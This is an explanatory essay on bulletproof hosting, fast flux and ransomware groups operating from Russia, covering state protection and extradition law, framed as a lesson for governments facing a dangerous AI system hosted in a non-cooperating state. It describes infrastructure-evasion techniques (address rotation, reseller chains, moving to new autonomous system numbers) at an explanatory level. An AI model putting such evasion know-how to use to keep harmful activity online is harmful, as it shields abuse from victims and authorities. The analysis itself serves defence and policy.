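# Russia as a haven for bulletproof hosting and ransomware, and what it suggests about sheltering a dangerous AI system

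## What is bulletproof hosting, and where are the servers?

Bulletproof hosting is the business of renting out servers and network addresses with a promise to ignore abuse complaints and police requests. Its customers are criminals who need a computer that stays online after someone has reported it. The trade dates from the mid-2000s, and Russia is its best-known base. Since then, hosting companies, botnet operators and ransomware groups have worked from Russian territory, mostly without trouble as long as they avoided Russian targets. Russia does not extradite its citizens and has only occasionally arrested the people involved.

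That record is relevant to a newer concern, dangerous AI systems, meaning those that are causing serious harm, or are about to, and whose operators cannot or will not stop them. If such a system runs on servers in a non-cooperating state, meaning one that refuses or ignores another state's request to stop harmful activity on its territory, other governments face a difficulty they already know from ransomware. How similar the two cases are depends partly on how criminal hosting works and where its servers are.

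Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. Many groups do both, and threaten to publish the stolen files on a "leak site" if the victim doesn't pay. Much of the trade runs as ransomware-as-a-service, in which a core group supplies the software and affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. *The Russian-Speaking Underground* (Yarochkin, Kropotov and McArdle, 2025), a study for the security company Trend Micro, describes a further division of labour, with separate negotiators, business analysts and specialists in breaking into a victim's network. Leak sites and the portals where victims negotiate both need servers that will stay online despite victims' complaints.

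A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, for instance to send spam or to flood a website with traffic. A command-and-control server sends orders to the infected computers and receives data from them. Malware has to "call home" to report its status and fetch instructions, according to *Fast Flux* (2025), a joint advisory by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies. If the server disappears, the criminals lose contact with the infected computers. Ordinary hosting companies mostly remove such customers once they have identified them, but bulletproof hosts let them stay for a fee. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls the word "bulletproof" "pure marketing" in *"Bulletproof" hosting providers* (2025), because these services are as open to disruption as any others. One host can serve hundreds of criminals at a time.

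### The hosting chain

A criminal's server depends on a chain of suppliers: a reseller, a hosting company, a firm that leases out IP addresses, an upstream internet provider and a data centre. Any of them could cut off the service. Not every host uses all of them, and one firm sometimes fills several roles.

Police can arrest the customer if they learn who it is, but hosts make this hard. Many have no shopfront, deal only by email or messaging and do not check identities, according to *Threat Activity Enablers* by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. Hosts also keep changing each customer's IP addresses and domain names, so an investigator who has an address from the day of an attack may be unable to tell who was using it at the time.

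Large providers lease blocks of servers to resellers, who rent them out with fewer restrictions, according to *Hiding in Plain Sight* by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed machines. The provider can end the reseller's contract, but it may not know what the reseller's customers are doing. Resellers can also replace a host that fails. In *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), the security company Intel 471 describes a seller called reming, allegedly once a reseller for an established host, who appears to have opened a rival service after that host went down in April 2026, charging $80 for one domain name.

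The hosting company receives the complaints, and a court in its country of registration could order it to comply or close. Some hosts obstruct complaints. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, mentions hosts that demand burdensome paperwork before considering a takedown request, and others that handle complaints through temporary email addresses. Shell companies protect hosts better. Qurium (2024), a digital-rights organisation, traced the network behind Doppelganger, a Russian disinformation campaign, and found that its operators used British-registered companies to set up a series of new internet providers. Recorded Future (2026) also reports high-risk hosts that rebranded quickly and kept operating despite sanctions and police pressure.

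Every machine on the internet also needs an IP address, the number other machines use to reach it. Regional registries allocate these numbers in blocks, and each larger network that announces blocks to the rest of the internet has its own identifier, called an autonomous system number. A hosting company can lease addresses instead of owning them. Addresses of the older and more common type, IPv4, are scarce, and this has created a legal leasing market. *WHEREIS* (2026), a study of where registered addresses are actually used, cites an estimate that 4.1% of all IPv4 space is leased. The owner of a block can end the lease, and other networks can refuse traffic from the block, often using blocklists from Spamhaus, a non-profit that tracks spam and malware.

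Hosts can evade filters that rely on an autonomous system number by moving the same addresses to a new number, which they can obtain within two to five business days, according to CISA and its partners. Many hosts also spread their servers over several networks and remain a small part of each, so blocking one of those networks entirely also cuts off lawful customers.

An upstream provider is the larger network that connects a hosting company to the rest of the internet. It can take all of a host's customers offline at once by refusing to carry the host's traffic, so it seems the best place to intervene. However, some upstream providers don't know whom they are serving because they deal with a reseller, and others serve many suspect hosts. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* identifies aurologic, a German company whose main site is in a data centre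 at Langen, as the upstream provider for a large concentration of high-risk networks. CISA and its partners recommend that internet providers check their customers' identities, block bad ranges of IP addresses for 90 days at a time, and write a code of conduct into their contracts with one another, but providers may decline to do so.

Staff at the data centre that houses a server can disconnect it, and police with a warrant can seize it. To guard against this, bulletproof hosts use virtual servers, which are portions of a physical machine that software makes behave like separate computers. A host can abandon one virtual server and start another elsewhere. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the lawful firms renting out these servers may not realise that their customer is a bulletproof host.

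### Fast flux

Fast flux means rapidly changing the addresses behind a domain name so that blocking one address does little. The operator does this by repeatedly updating the domain's entry in the domain name system, the directory computers use to look up the address for a name. A typical fast-flux domain changes its address every three to five minutes, according to the NSA, and can go through tens or hundreds of addresses in a day. Changing only these addresses is called single flux. In double flux, the operator also rotates the name servers, the machines that answer the lookups, so defenders have one fewer fixed target.

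The addresses in the directory belong to relays, commonly infected computers in a botnet, which pass the traffic on to the real server. One host advertised this on a criminal forum as a control panel feature, saying that customers could add a "dummy server interface" that would receive the complaints and Spamhaus listings instead of their own server. Defenders cannot simply block every name whose addresses keep changing, because lawful content delivery networks, which spread a website over many machines for speed, also rotate addresses.

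Rented machines can serve as relays, as can infected ones. Intel 471 mapped the service run by yalishanda, the man behind the St Petersburg host Media Land, as it stood in April 2026. It found 2,240 customer domains moving among 179 addresses, on machines from 19 hosting firms, some of which had rented out only one machine. Taking down the relays would have required the cooperation of all 19 firms, and the servers behind the relays would still have been running.

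### From owned machines to rented ones

Early hosts such as the Russian Business Network kept physical servers in data centres in countries with weak computer-crime laws. Criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers on the same cloud and hosting networks that lawful businesses use, Intel 471 writes. *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021) calls the older kind of host "monolithic", because it holds its own address space, and the newer kind "agile". A monolithic host is easier to spot because its addresses acquire a bad reputation, and upstream providers tend to drop it. An agile host hides among the customers of lawful firms. Dutch and Thai police took down an agile host, MaxiDed, in May 2018. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues used its databases for *Platforms in Everything*, the first study of a major bulletproof host based on the host's own records.

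Yarochkin and colleagues go further than the evidence supports when they write that bulletproof hosting, "as we knew it, no longer exists". They argue that criminals now meet the same needs in other ways, for example with residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from a home connection. But they also find hosting widely on sale in the underground, and Intel 471 was still recording new bulletproof services in 2026.

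*Malicious use of virtual machine infrastructure*, by the security company Sophos, gives an idea of how well the rented machines blend in. While investigating ransomware attacks in late 2025, Sophos analysts noticed that the attackers' machines had one of two computer names. The same names had appeared in earlier attacks with several well-known kinds of ransomware, but too many machines shared them for the names alone to link the attacks to one gang. A search on 19 December 2025 found 7,937 machines online with the first name and 3,645 with the second.

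The researchers then rented a virtual server from a hosting company, as any customer would, and it came with the second name. Both names came from ready-made Windows templates in VMmanager, a legal product that hosting firms use to set up virtual servers. VMmanager gives every copy of a template the same name, so a server rented by a criminal can share its name with thousands of others, some of them harmless.

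Sellers advertise a lot of this hosting on the messaging service Telegram. In *A Bulletproof Business?*, Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026) ran a text classifier over 1,116,071 messages from 167 criminal Telegram communities, sent from January 2023 to March 2025. The classifier labelled 207,244 messages (18.57%) as offers of infrastructure: hosting, virtual servers, remote desktops, proxies, private networks or bulk email systems. Sellers described the service as bulletproof in 37.66% of these offers, and in 62.3% of those for general hosting.

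A single community carried 50.3% of the infrastructure messages, but 562 sellers shared it, and the busiest seller overall accounted for only 3.43%. Shutting down the largest channel would therefore deprive many sellers of an audience but leave their servers running. The counts are rough. The classifier was trained on 261 hand-labelled messages, and when a person checked samples of its output, 78% of the messages it had flagged outside its training communities did offer infrastructure. The figure for the bulletproof label was 77%. A larger limitation is that any seller can claim to be bulletproof. Ricaldi and colleagues measured these claims and had no data on how long the servers lasted or which country they were in.

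### CyberBunker 2.0

A host can resist complaints for years without a state to protect it. From 2013, a company known as CyberBunker rented out servers in a decommissioned NATO bunker in Germany. It offered to host everything except child pornography and "anything related to terrorism", and to keep its customers online "no matter what". German prosecutors alleged that the customers included Flugsvamp, a marketplace with around 90% of Sweden's online drug trade. The German government had no interest in shielding the business, yet it ran for six years, until 600 armed police seized the bunker in September 2019.

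Kopp and colleagues reconstructed CyberBunker's activity from old domain records, archived web pages and six weeks of traffic samples from the summer of 2019. The samples came from a major internet provider and from an exchange where networks pass traffic to one another. Upstream providers often drop bulletproof hosts, so the researchers looked for signs that CyberBunker had repeatedly had to find new ones. They found that each of its three address blocks kept the same upstream providers from June 2013 until the raid. A detection method based on frequent changes of provider would therefore have missed the host. The routing records cannot show whether those companies stayed because they received few complaints or because they chose to disregard them.

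It was hard to tell what the business was from its public websites. The researchers found 1,159 domains at the bunker's addresses and recovered pages for 468. The largest group, 152, were blogs with automatically generated text, and 112 were empty parked domains. Only 33 were classified under drugs.

Machines in the bunker were scanning more than 22 million internet addresses for a weakness in customers' routers. Their outgoing web traffic also contained an unusual number of packets of 200 to 300 bytes. Normal web traffic consists mainly of much smaller and much larger packets, and two other hosting companies used for comparison did not show the same pattern. Kopp and colleagues think the packets probably came from command-and-control servers communicating with infected machines. The samples couldn't confirm this because they held no message contents, but a separate forensic study after the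 raid found command-and-control servers for several botnets.

CyberBunker needed only a willing owner and upstream providers that kept carrying its traffic to ignore complaints. State protection would have made a difference in September 2019, because a protecting state would not have sent the police.

### People, companies and machines

A state can be a haven for people by declining to arrest or extradite them, for companies by letting them keep their registration, bank accounts and contracts despite foreign complaints, and for machines by refusing to seize them or have them disconnected. If someone whom Russia will not extradite runs a server in Frankfurt, German police can seize the server without Russia's help, but they cannot arrest the operator, who can rent another. Yarochkin and colleagues estimate that criminals with well-automated systems often need only a few days to rebuild after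 a takedown.

"Russian" hosting often means Russian people and companies using servers in other countries. Qurium found that Aeza, a Russian host, had a presence in Moscow and in two Frankfurt data centres, and bought its international connections from a Czech and a German provider. The people may also be outside Russia. Yarochkin and colleagues warn against confusing "Russian" with "Russian-speaking", because the criminal forums draw members from across the former Soviet Union and beyond, many of whom have moved abroad in recent years.

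Some of the servers are in Russia. Yarochkin and colleagues write that criminals increasingly choose a location according to whom they attack, because it is hard for Western governments to get a server taken down in Russia, and just as hard for Russia to get one taken down in Ukraine. In the Sophos count, most of the machines with the two names from the ransomware attacks were in Russia, but two other template names, each on more than 7,000 machines and each with its own history of criminal use, were most common in Germany and in the Netherlands. Those totals include machines rented by lawful customers, so they are a better guide to where such machines are for rent than to where criminals keep theirs. Censys points out that there is no authoritative list of bulletproof hosts, so nobody can say what share of their servers is in Russia.

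## How has Russia treated these groups, and what ties them to the state?

Russia has usually not acted on foreign complaints about its cybercriminals. Some of the best-known suspects lived there openly for years after another government had charged them, and a few worked for Russian intelligence. It is harder to say how far this amounts to a policy, because the detailed evidence concerns a handful of groups and comes mostly from Russia's adversaries.

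Several agencies deal with these people. The Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, handles domestic security and counterintelligence. The Interior Ministry runs the police, including Department K, which investigates computer crime. Some criminals also had contacts in the SVR, the civilian foreign intelligence service, and the GRU, the military one.

A British detective found in the mid-2000s that Russia's police and the FSB don't always want the same thing. A ring of hackers had been flooding British gambling sites with traffic and demanding tens of thousands of dollars to stop. The detective spent most of three years in Russia working with the Interior Ministry, according to Menn (2010), a journalist's book about the case. In 2006 a Russian court sentenced three of the hackers to eight years' hard labour.

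More senior suspects were harder to reach. When police raided a hosting company in St Petersburg, they sawed through a vault door and found only a dumbwaiter. Someone had used it to remove the servers, apparently after a tip-off. The detective also wanted to arrest "King Arthur", whom he suspected of running bank-card fraud worth millions. His police colleagues first told him that the man was a nobody earning $200 a month. He eventually learned that the FSB knew about King Arthur and had no interest in arresting him. British and American police interpreted this as a sign that the FSB wanted King Arthur's help with attacks on its opponents.

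### The Russian Business Network

The Russian Business Network (RBN) was the best-known bulletproof host of 2006 and 2007. Krebs (2007) reported in *Shadowy Russian Firm Seen as Conduit for Cybercrime* that it operated from St Petersburg and charged about $600 a month, roughly ten times the normal price. New customers had to prove that they were not police, usually by showing that they were already stealing data. Security experts linked groups on its network to about half of the phishing in 2006 (the use of fake messages and websites to obtain people's financial details). One of those groups stole about $150 million from bank accounts in a year.

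Several private security experts told Krebs that US agencies had tried and failed to get Russia's help in arresting the people behind RBN and shutting it down. Russia's Interior Ministry said only that it could not discuss the network. An FBI official would not comment on RBN but said that a government may seem to ignore a request because it is running a secret investigation. British investigators knew of no prosecution resulting from any such investigation in Russia.

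Alexander Gostev, an analyst at the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, said RBN was legally "clean" because it sold hosting and its customers committed the crimes. He said Russian police also needed a victim's complaint to open an investigation, and no victim had filed one because the customers mostly attacked foreigners. RBN's spokesman, who went by "Jaret", dismissed the accusations as "guesswork" in a *Wired* interview that appears in the Shadowserver Foundation's *AS40989* (2019).

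Foreign investigators thought RBN had protection, but disagreed about how high it went. Andy Auld, head of intelligence for the e-crime department of Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency, said in 2009 that the company had the police, judiciary and local government of St Petersburg "firmly in its pocket", according to Silicon UK's *Russian Police And Internet Registry Accused Of Aiding Cybercrime*. The Economist's *A walk on the dark side in St Petersburg* (2007) reported that investigators at the security company VeriSign suspected high-level political backing. Auld's account is stronger because his agency had met what he called "quite obvious hurdles" when dealing with the Russian police, but he did not publicly identify any official or payment.

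RBN disappeared from St Petersburg in November 2007. It gave up most of its internet addresses after several upstream providers dropped it, according to The Washington Post's *Most sophisticated cyber criminal networks* (2007). One of them, the Italian-owned Tiscali, acted at the British agency's prompting, a researcher told the security professionals' association ASIS International in *Russian Cybercrooks Adopt Lower Profile* (2008). An insider had given RBN two days' warning. It moved to addresses on a Chinese network and, when those also went down, to servers in Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India and elsewhere.

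ASIS International adds that the Russian authorities then forced RBN to close, and quotes an unnamed American analyst in Russia who attributed the closure to bad publicity. If that is right, the authorities could have closed RBN earlier and chose not to. This evidence is weak, though, and the loss of RBN's upstream providers could explain why it disappeared, even if Russia did nothing. Nobody went to prison for running RBN, and by 2009 Auld believed that the same people were operating again under a different business model.

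### Evgeniy Bogachev and GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus was a botnet of 500,000 to a million infected computers. Its malware recorded keystrokes and altered banking web pages to steal customers' login details. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian who used the alias "slavik", with creating and running the botnet.

American investigators had already given the FSB Bogachev's alias and information about the malware while the United States and Russia were still cooperating on cybercrime, according to *Dark Covenant* (2021), Recorded Future's study of links between the Russian state and criminals. The company's unnamed sources also said that Russia may at first have taken part in Operation Tovar, the multinational effort to take down the botnet in 2014, and withdrawn at the last minute. Bogachev did not go to prison, and in 2021 Recorded Future described him as living in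 luxury in the Black Sea city of Anapa.

Someone used the botnet to search infected American computers for documents containing phrases such as "top secret" and "Department of Defense". Such documents are of little use to a bank thief, so the searches suggest espionage, but they do not show who ordered them or whether Bogachev took part willingly. Ukraine's Interior Ministry claimed that a special FSB unit supervised his work, and a former FBI official said much the same. Ukraine was in conflict with Russia by then and had reason to publicise such a claim. Recorded Future could not definitively confirm the connection.

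### The Yahoo breach

The case against the FSB is more specific in the theft of data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. In March 2017, US prosecutors announced charges against two FSB officers, Dmitry Dokuchaev and Igor Sushchin, and two hackers, Alexsey Belan and Karim Baratov. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* sets out the allegations.

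A European country arrested Belan in June 2013 at America's request, but he escaped to Russia before it could extradite him. The next month Interpol sent its member countries, including Russia, a red notice asking police to detain him. Prosecutors allege that instead of detaining Belan, the two officers used him to break into Yahoo in 2014. He copied part of its user database and gained access to the tool it used to manage accounts. These allowed the conspirators to forge cookies, the small files a website uses to recognize someone who has already logged in, and they used the forged cookies to get into at least 6,500 accounts.

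Many of the victims, such as Russian journalists, Russian and US officials, and employees of a Russian cybersecurity company, were natural targets for an intelligence service. Belan also made money for himself by searching emails for gift card and credit card numbers and stealing contacts from more than 30 million accounts to send spam. The officers allegedly helped him avoid arrest by telling him about the FSB's hacking investigations and its methods for identifying hackers.

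Dokuchaev worked in the FSB's Center for Information Security, and US officials said that the unit behind the conspiracy was the FBI's point of contact in Moscow for cybercrime. If so, the FBI was supposed to seek help from a unit that was working with one of the men it wanted. The indictment gives names, dates and methods, which makes it much better evidence than general claims about protection, but neither officer has stood trial on the charges.

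Russia did prosecute Dokuchaev, but for treason rather than the crimes alleged in the US charges. Police arrested him in late 2016, before those charges became public, and a court later sentenced him to six years. He had allegedly passed information about a cybercriminal to US intelligence. Sergei Mikhailov, a more senior officer at the centre, received 22 years, and Ruslan Stoyanov, a former Kaspersky employee, received 14. Russian prosecutors accused those two of giving the FBI classified information about Pavel Vrublevsky, a payments businessman. Whether or not the charges were true, other officers could see that helping American investigators was dangerous.

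### Evil Corp

Evil Corp, a Moscow group that Maksim Yakubets ran with several relatives, has the closest alleged relationship with the Russian state of any ransomware group. It first stole from banks with malware called Dridex and turned to ransomware in 2017. The main public account is *Evil Corp* (2024), by the National Crime Agency, the British police agency for serious crime. The account estimates that the group extorted $300 million.

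According to the agency, Russian intelligence services tasked Evil Corp with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies before 2019. Yakubets managed the relationship and developed or sought contacts in the FSB, SVR and GRU. His father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior official in the FSB's Vympel special unit, helped arrange introductions. The Record noted that Benderskiy does not appear to hold an official post now, so his influence seems to rest on personal connections.

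In December 2019 the United States charged Yakubets, imposed sanctions on the group and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. The US Treasury said that he had been working for the FSB as of 2017 and was applying for a licence to handle classified information in April 2018. According to the British account, Benderskiy responded by providing Yakubets and other senior members with security and making sure that the Russian authorities did not pursue them. In December 2022 one former leader, Igor Turashev, entered a programming contest run by the Wagner mercenary group, and his company came third. Members were still operating from Russia in 2024.

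The National Crime Agency says it drew on police intelligence, assessments by Britain's cybersecurity agency, private companies' reports and open sources. It does not show which source supports which claim, and it gives no example of an attack that a Russian agency ordered. The British and American accounts agree, but they are not independent because the two governments worked together on the case. Even so, the claims concern named people and specific years, and Benderskiy's family tie to Yakubets is a plausible reason for the protection.

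### Trickbot, Conti and LockBit

Investigators know much more about the daily work of Trickbot and Conti, because someone leaked their internal messages in 2022. Trickbot was a gang that ran a botnet and developed the Conti ransomware, and the two groups shared many members. In the messages, members asked a leader called "Stern" to approve attacks and to approve lawyers for colleagues under arrest in the United States.

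BleepingComputer reported that in May 2025 Germany's federal police identified Stern as Vitalii Kovalev, a 36-year-old Russian, and Interpol issued a red notice for him. The United States had charged him in 2023 but described him then only as a senior figure. German police believe he lives in Russia. In April 2026 they named two more suspects there, both Russian, as leaders of the GandCrab and REvil ransomware groups, according to ThaiCERT's *Germany Unmasks Leaders of GandCrab and REvil Ransomware Groups* (2026).

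Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) collects several references to Russian intelligence from the leaked chats. A member called "Professor" prepared a list for the GRU, and some researchers think it contained past victims. He also wrote about "paying" contacts in the SVR who wanted information on COVID-19. It is unclear whether the SVR paid him for information or he paid its officers to leave him alone. Members also discussed targeting people at Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, supposedly for the FSB.

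The messages are valuable because the people who wrote them did not expect the police to read them. But criminals also boast to one another, and investigators have to work out who is behind each alias. In a leak from another group, Black Basta, a malware developer claimed that "Bentley", the leader of Trickbot, had links to the FSB. Recorded Future takes Bentley to be Kovalev, but its own list of suspects includes two men with that alias, which weakens the claim as evidence about Kovalev.

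Recorded Future also repeats an unnamed researcher's allegation that a member of the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, flew to Dubai on private planes with Conti members. It infers from this that he was probably protecting them. The flights, if they happened, would show that he knew them, but not that he protected them. Russian police have briefly detained a few people from Conti and Trickbot. As of October 2025, Recorded Future had seen no action against Kovalev or the three other Trickbot suspects Germany named with him.

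The public evidence of state ties is weaker for the leader of LockBit, which was one of the largest ransomware-as-a-service operations for several years. In May 2024 British, US and Australian authorities named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national. The person who posted under the leader's alias denied being Khoroshev. US prosecutors charged Khoroshev with fraud, extortion and hacking, but not with working for Russian intelligence. Russia did not arrest him that year. The National Crime Agency says that Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, Yakubets's deputy at Evil Corp, was a LockBit affiliate. This connects one of LockBit's customers to a group with state ties, but it is weak evidence that Khoroshev had such ties himself.

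### The rule on victims

Groups that had no known contact with the intelligence services still followed an unwritten rule not to attack Russia. DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024), by Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes this as part of a "social contract" with the Kremlin. Under this contract, hackers should mainly attack foreigners, avoid undermining Russia's foreign policy and help the authorities when asked. In most of the rare arrests that become public, the suspects had stolen from Russians or targeted them.

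The rule usually extends to the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics. Programmers often build it into the malware, which checks the computer's language or keyboard settings before encrypting any files and stops if it finds Russian or certain other languages of the region. This is useful in ransomware-as-a-service, where the core group cannot supervise every affiliate. The test is crude, though, and may not protect a Russian company that runs its computers in English.

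More recently, some operators have also put the BRICS countries off limits. BRICS is a bloc of emerging economies that includes Russia, China, India and Brazil. Recorded Future noticed the change in advertisements for ransomware affiliates after May 2024, a period in which at least 21 new programmes opened to applicants. It thinks the operators want to avoid harming Russia's partners and losing their protection at home. That is plausible, but there is no published evidence that an official asked for the change. Not all groups follow the rule. In 2024, leak sites listed 100 victims in India, the most of any Asian country and the seventh most in the world.

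The rule could have arisen without any bargain with the state. Gostev's explanation of RBN's position suggests that when a criminal leaves Russians alone, the Russian police have no complainant. Hackers could have learned from experience that foreign victims were safer and taught newcomers the rule. But the lack of local complaints cannot explain why Russia ignored foreign warrants and red notices, which named both victims and suspects.

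The rule also affects estimates of how much ransomware money goes to Russians. The usual figure, 74% of the world's ransomware income in 2021, comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. DFRLab cites it as the share of "Russia-linked hackers". Chainalysis added up the ransoms paid to each type of ransomware and counted a type as Russian if it had ties to Evil Corp, if its code spared computers in CIS countries, or if other signs, such as language, suggested a Russian connection. A group based elsewhere could therefore count as Russian because it used the same language check. The figure also includes money going to people with links to Russia who live in other countries.

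The ransomware market has changed a great deal since 2021. Total ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, according to Chainalysis figures quoted by Recorded Future. Two of the largest groups, LockBit and ALPHV, collapsed. The National Crime Agency's *Cybercrime* page still attributes most major attacks to Russian-speaking groups that offer ransomware as a service. This suggests they remain dominant, but a count of attacks doesn't measure their share of ransom payments.

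### Direct, indirect and tacit links

In 2021, the security company Recorded Future divided criminals' ties to the Russian state into three kinds. A direct link is a precise connection between a state institution and a criminal. The company's main example is Dokuchaev, a former payment-card fraudster whom the FSB reportedly recruited by threatening to prosecute him. An indirect link exists where there are clear signs that the state is using a criminal's people or equipment, but no proof of a direct connection, as with GameOver Zeus. A tacit agreement exists where criminals act on their own in ways that suit the state, and the authorities choose not to stop them.

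These categories describe how close a tie is, but the evidence for a close tie can be poor. Konstantin Kozlovsky, who led a gang called Lurk, claimed from a Russian jail that he had hacked the US Democratic Party in 2016 on the FSB's orders. That would be a direct tie, but nobody has confirmed his account, he had an obvious motive to make himself look important, and US prosecutors blamed the hack on the GRU.

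Indictments are the best public evidence for particular links because prosecutors must make specific allegations that they may later have to prove in court, though they rarely have to while the accused stay in Russia. Official statements that accompany sanctions can be just as specific but give outsiders less to check. Leaked chats show what insiders told each other, but insiders may boast, and it can be unclear who is behind an alias. Anonymous sources are weaker still. One told Recorded Future that Bogachev had been a go-between for a Kremlin adviser who was paying for disinformation, but readers cannot judge how that person knew.

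The case for a link is stronger when several kinds of evidence support it, as they do for Roman Seleznev, a payment-card thief whose father sat in the Duma. In 2009 US agents went to Moscow and gave the FSB information about him. A month later he announced his retirement and deleted his forum profiles, then returned under new names. US prosecutors concluded that the FSB had probably warned him, and he had told an associate that the FSB protected him. A former FBI official described a wider pattern in which suspects disappeared after the Americans had identified them to Russia and later turned up working for its government.

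The "tacit" category rests mostly on inference from inaction, which is the weakest evidence. Recorded Future argues that Russia's extensive surveillance lets the authorities know what the criminals are doing, so their failure to act shows tolerance or approval. Mikhailov, while still at the FSB, told one of the company's sources that the agency could see into some criminal forums through informants, but he also said that it did not have enough technical experts. Officials who know about a crime may also fail to act because someone has paid them or because they do not consider it serious.

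In 2025 Recorded Future claimed that Russia had moved from "passive tolerance to active management" of these groups. In this view Russia is now a conditional safe haven, which protects some criminals and gives up others depending on how much they help or harm the state. After Operation Endgame, a Western campaign against malware networks that began in May 2024, Russian investigators raided the money-laundering service Cryptex but left Trickbot's leaders alone. Recorded Future thinks Trickbot was more useful to the state because its members had supplied information to the intelligence services, while Cryptex only handled money.

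The contrast is real, but it does not establish a change in policy. Recorded Future calls the shift since 2023 "measurable", yet its timeline lists only eight Russian actions, all between July 2024 and June 2025, and gives no count for earlier years. It also dates the arrests of REvil members to 2023, though they took place in January 2022, before the supposed shift. The company treats such events as indicators, not proof, and acknowledges that its idea of a safe haven leaves out bribery and rivalry between Russian agencies. Either could lead investigators to go after the criminals with the weakest protectors, which would produce the same pattern.

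### Policy, bribery or weak policing?

Russian leaders deny wrongdoing. In an NBC News interview in June 2021, President Vladimir Putin said accusations that Russia itself carried out cyberattacks and interfered in elections were unfounded, and that the accusers had never produced "any kind of evidence or proof." His denial only partly answered the charge that Russia shelters criminals. His objection was fair for claims that rest on secret intelligence, but the United States had already published its detailed Yahoo indictment.

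Limited police capacity is the most innocent explanation for Russia's inaction, and it probably accounts for some of it in the early years, when the crimes were new and the victims were abroad. In 2008 ASIS International reported that Russian law enforcement had limited resources and too few officers with technical training, and an analyst at VeriSign said that officials rarely saw cybercrime as a serious offence. The explanation is less convincing for later years. Within about a week of the Western action against Cryptex in 2024, Russian investigators said they had arrested nearly 100 people, which they could hardly have done without earlier surveillance. A lack of skill also does not explain why nobody detained Belan, whose name and alleged crimes were on an Interpol notice.

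Bribery is easier to document. In a chat from January 2010, the alleged co-owner of a spam business discussed buying protection from a Russian criminal investigation, according to Krebs on Security (2011). The authorities charged him that October anyway. In the city of Perm, FSB officer Grigory Tsaregorodtsev discovered a group of hackers in 2016 and asked them for money instead of arresting them. The hackers, who sold stolen American payment-card data, paid him $1.7 million, according to DFRLab, and he eventually owned 100 gold bars.

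The arrangement failed in February 2022, when Department K arrested six of the hackers, who told the police about Tsaregorodtsev. A court sentenced him to nine years in prison in April 2024. His lawyers argued that he had committed fraud, not bribery, because he had not delivered the protection he sold. Sherman thinks the FSB may have let him be prosecuted to preserve its credibility with other criminals who pay for protection. This is speculation, and Sherman admits the reasons for the original arrests are unclear. But the police arrested the hackers even though they had stolen from Americans and were under an FSB officer's protection, which is hard to reconcile with a single policy that every agency follows.

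Some members of Conti saw a similar division. They thought the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware, while the police and federal investigators sided with the Americans. They had practical reasons to understand the difference, but they said this in 2021, when Russia was briefly cooperating with the United States.

State policy best explains the treatment of a small number of people. If the US and British accounts are right, Belan and Yakubets worked for Russian intelligence for years, which goes beyond a corrupt officer taking money to ignore them. Stoyanov, the former Kaspersky employee, warned after his conviction that officials would be tempted to let hackers steal abroad in exchange for intelligence. He was a prisoner with a grievance, but he had worked in both the police and the security industry. He also predicted that such hackers would eventually rob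 Russians too. That risk gives the state its own reason to enforce the rule about whom they may target.

For most hosts and ransomware affiliates, there is no public evidence of such work. Bribes, disputes between agencies and a lack of interest in foreign victims can explain why they remain free, without any order from the Kremlin. These motives can also mix, since an officer may start by taking a hacker's money and later ask for stolen documents. Professor's ambiguous remark about "paying" contacts could refer to either stage.

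A foreign government's options for ending the shelter depend on the reason for it. If the police lack skill or evidence, outside help can lead to convictions, as it did in the gambling case. If a local officer has taken a bribe, another agency may be willing to intervene. But if an intelligence service is using the suspect, sending evidence to Moscow may only warn the suspect, as it apparently did with Seleznev.

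## Why does Russia not extradite, and what happens instead?

Under Article 61 of *The Constitution of the Russian Federation*, a Russian citizen "may not be deported out of Russia or extradited to another state". The Criminal Code repeats the ban, and no official has the power to make an exception. A foreign request to extradite a Russian citizen therefore fails however strong the evidence is.

On paper, foreigners have less protection from extradition than Russian citizens. Under the statutes in the University of Nottingham's *Extradition*, Russia may extradite a foreign or stateless person for an act that is a crime in both countries and carries more than a year in prison, either under a treaty or on the understanding that the other state would do the same for Russia. The Prosecutor General or a deputy decides. But the Prosecutor General may refuse if the crime took place on Russian territory,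 and a Ukrainian ransomware affiliate who attacks foreign companies from a flat in Moscow has arguably committed the crime there.

Many other countries also bar the extradition of their own citizens. A British minister told a member of the House of Lords that Article 61 was "not an unusual position to take" and that many of Britain's EU partners had similar provisions, according to Hansard (1995), the record of the UK Parliament. A state with such a rule can still try its citizens at home. Whether Russia prosecutes its hackers is therefore a better test of whether it shelters them than its refusal to extradite them.

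### Prosecution at home

Russian courts have the necessary jurisdiction under two main rules, which the University of Nottingham's *Jurisdiction* reproduces. Article 11 of the Criminal Code covers anyone who commits a crime on Russian territory. Article 12 covers citizens who commit crimes abroad, unless a foreign court has already convicted them. An older version of Article 12 also required the act to be a crime in the country where it took place. A 2006 amendment replaced that condition with a requirement that the crime harm interests protected by the Russian code.

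Neither version should prevent a ransomware prosecution, since Russia also treats extortion and unauthorised access to data as crimes. In practice, evidence is hard to get because the victims, their computers and the investigators who studied the attack are usually abroad, so Russian prosecutors need foreign help to build a case. Russia has overcome this difficulty at least once, in the REvil prosecutions, after the United States provided information.

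### The legal assistance treaty

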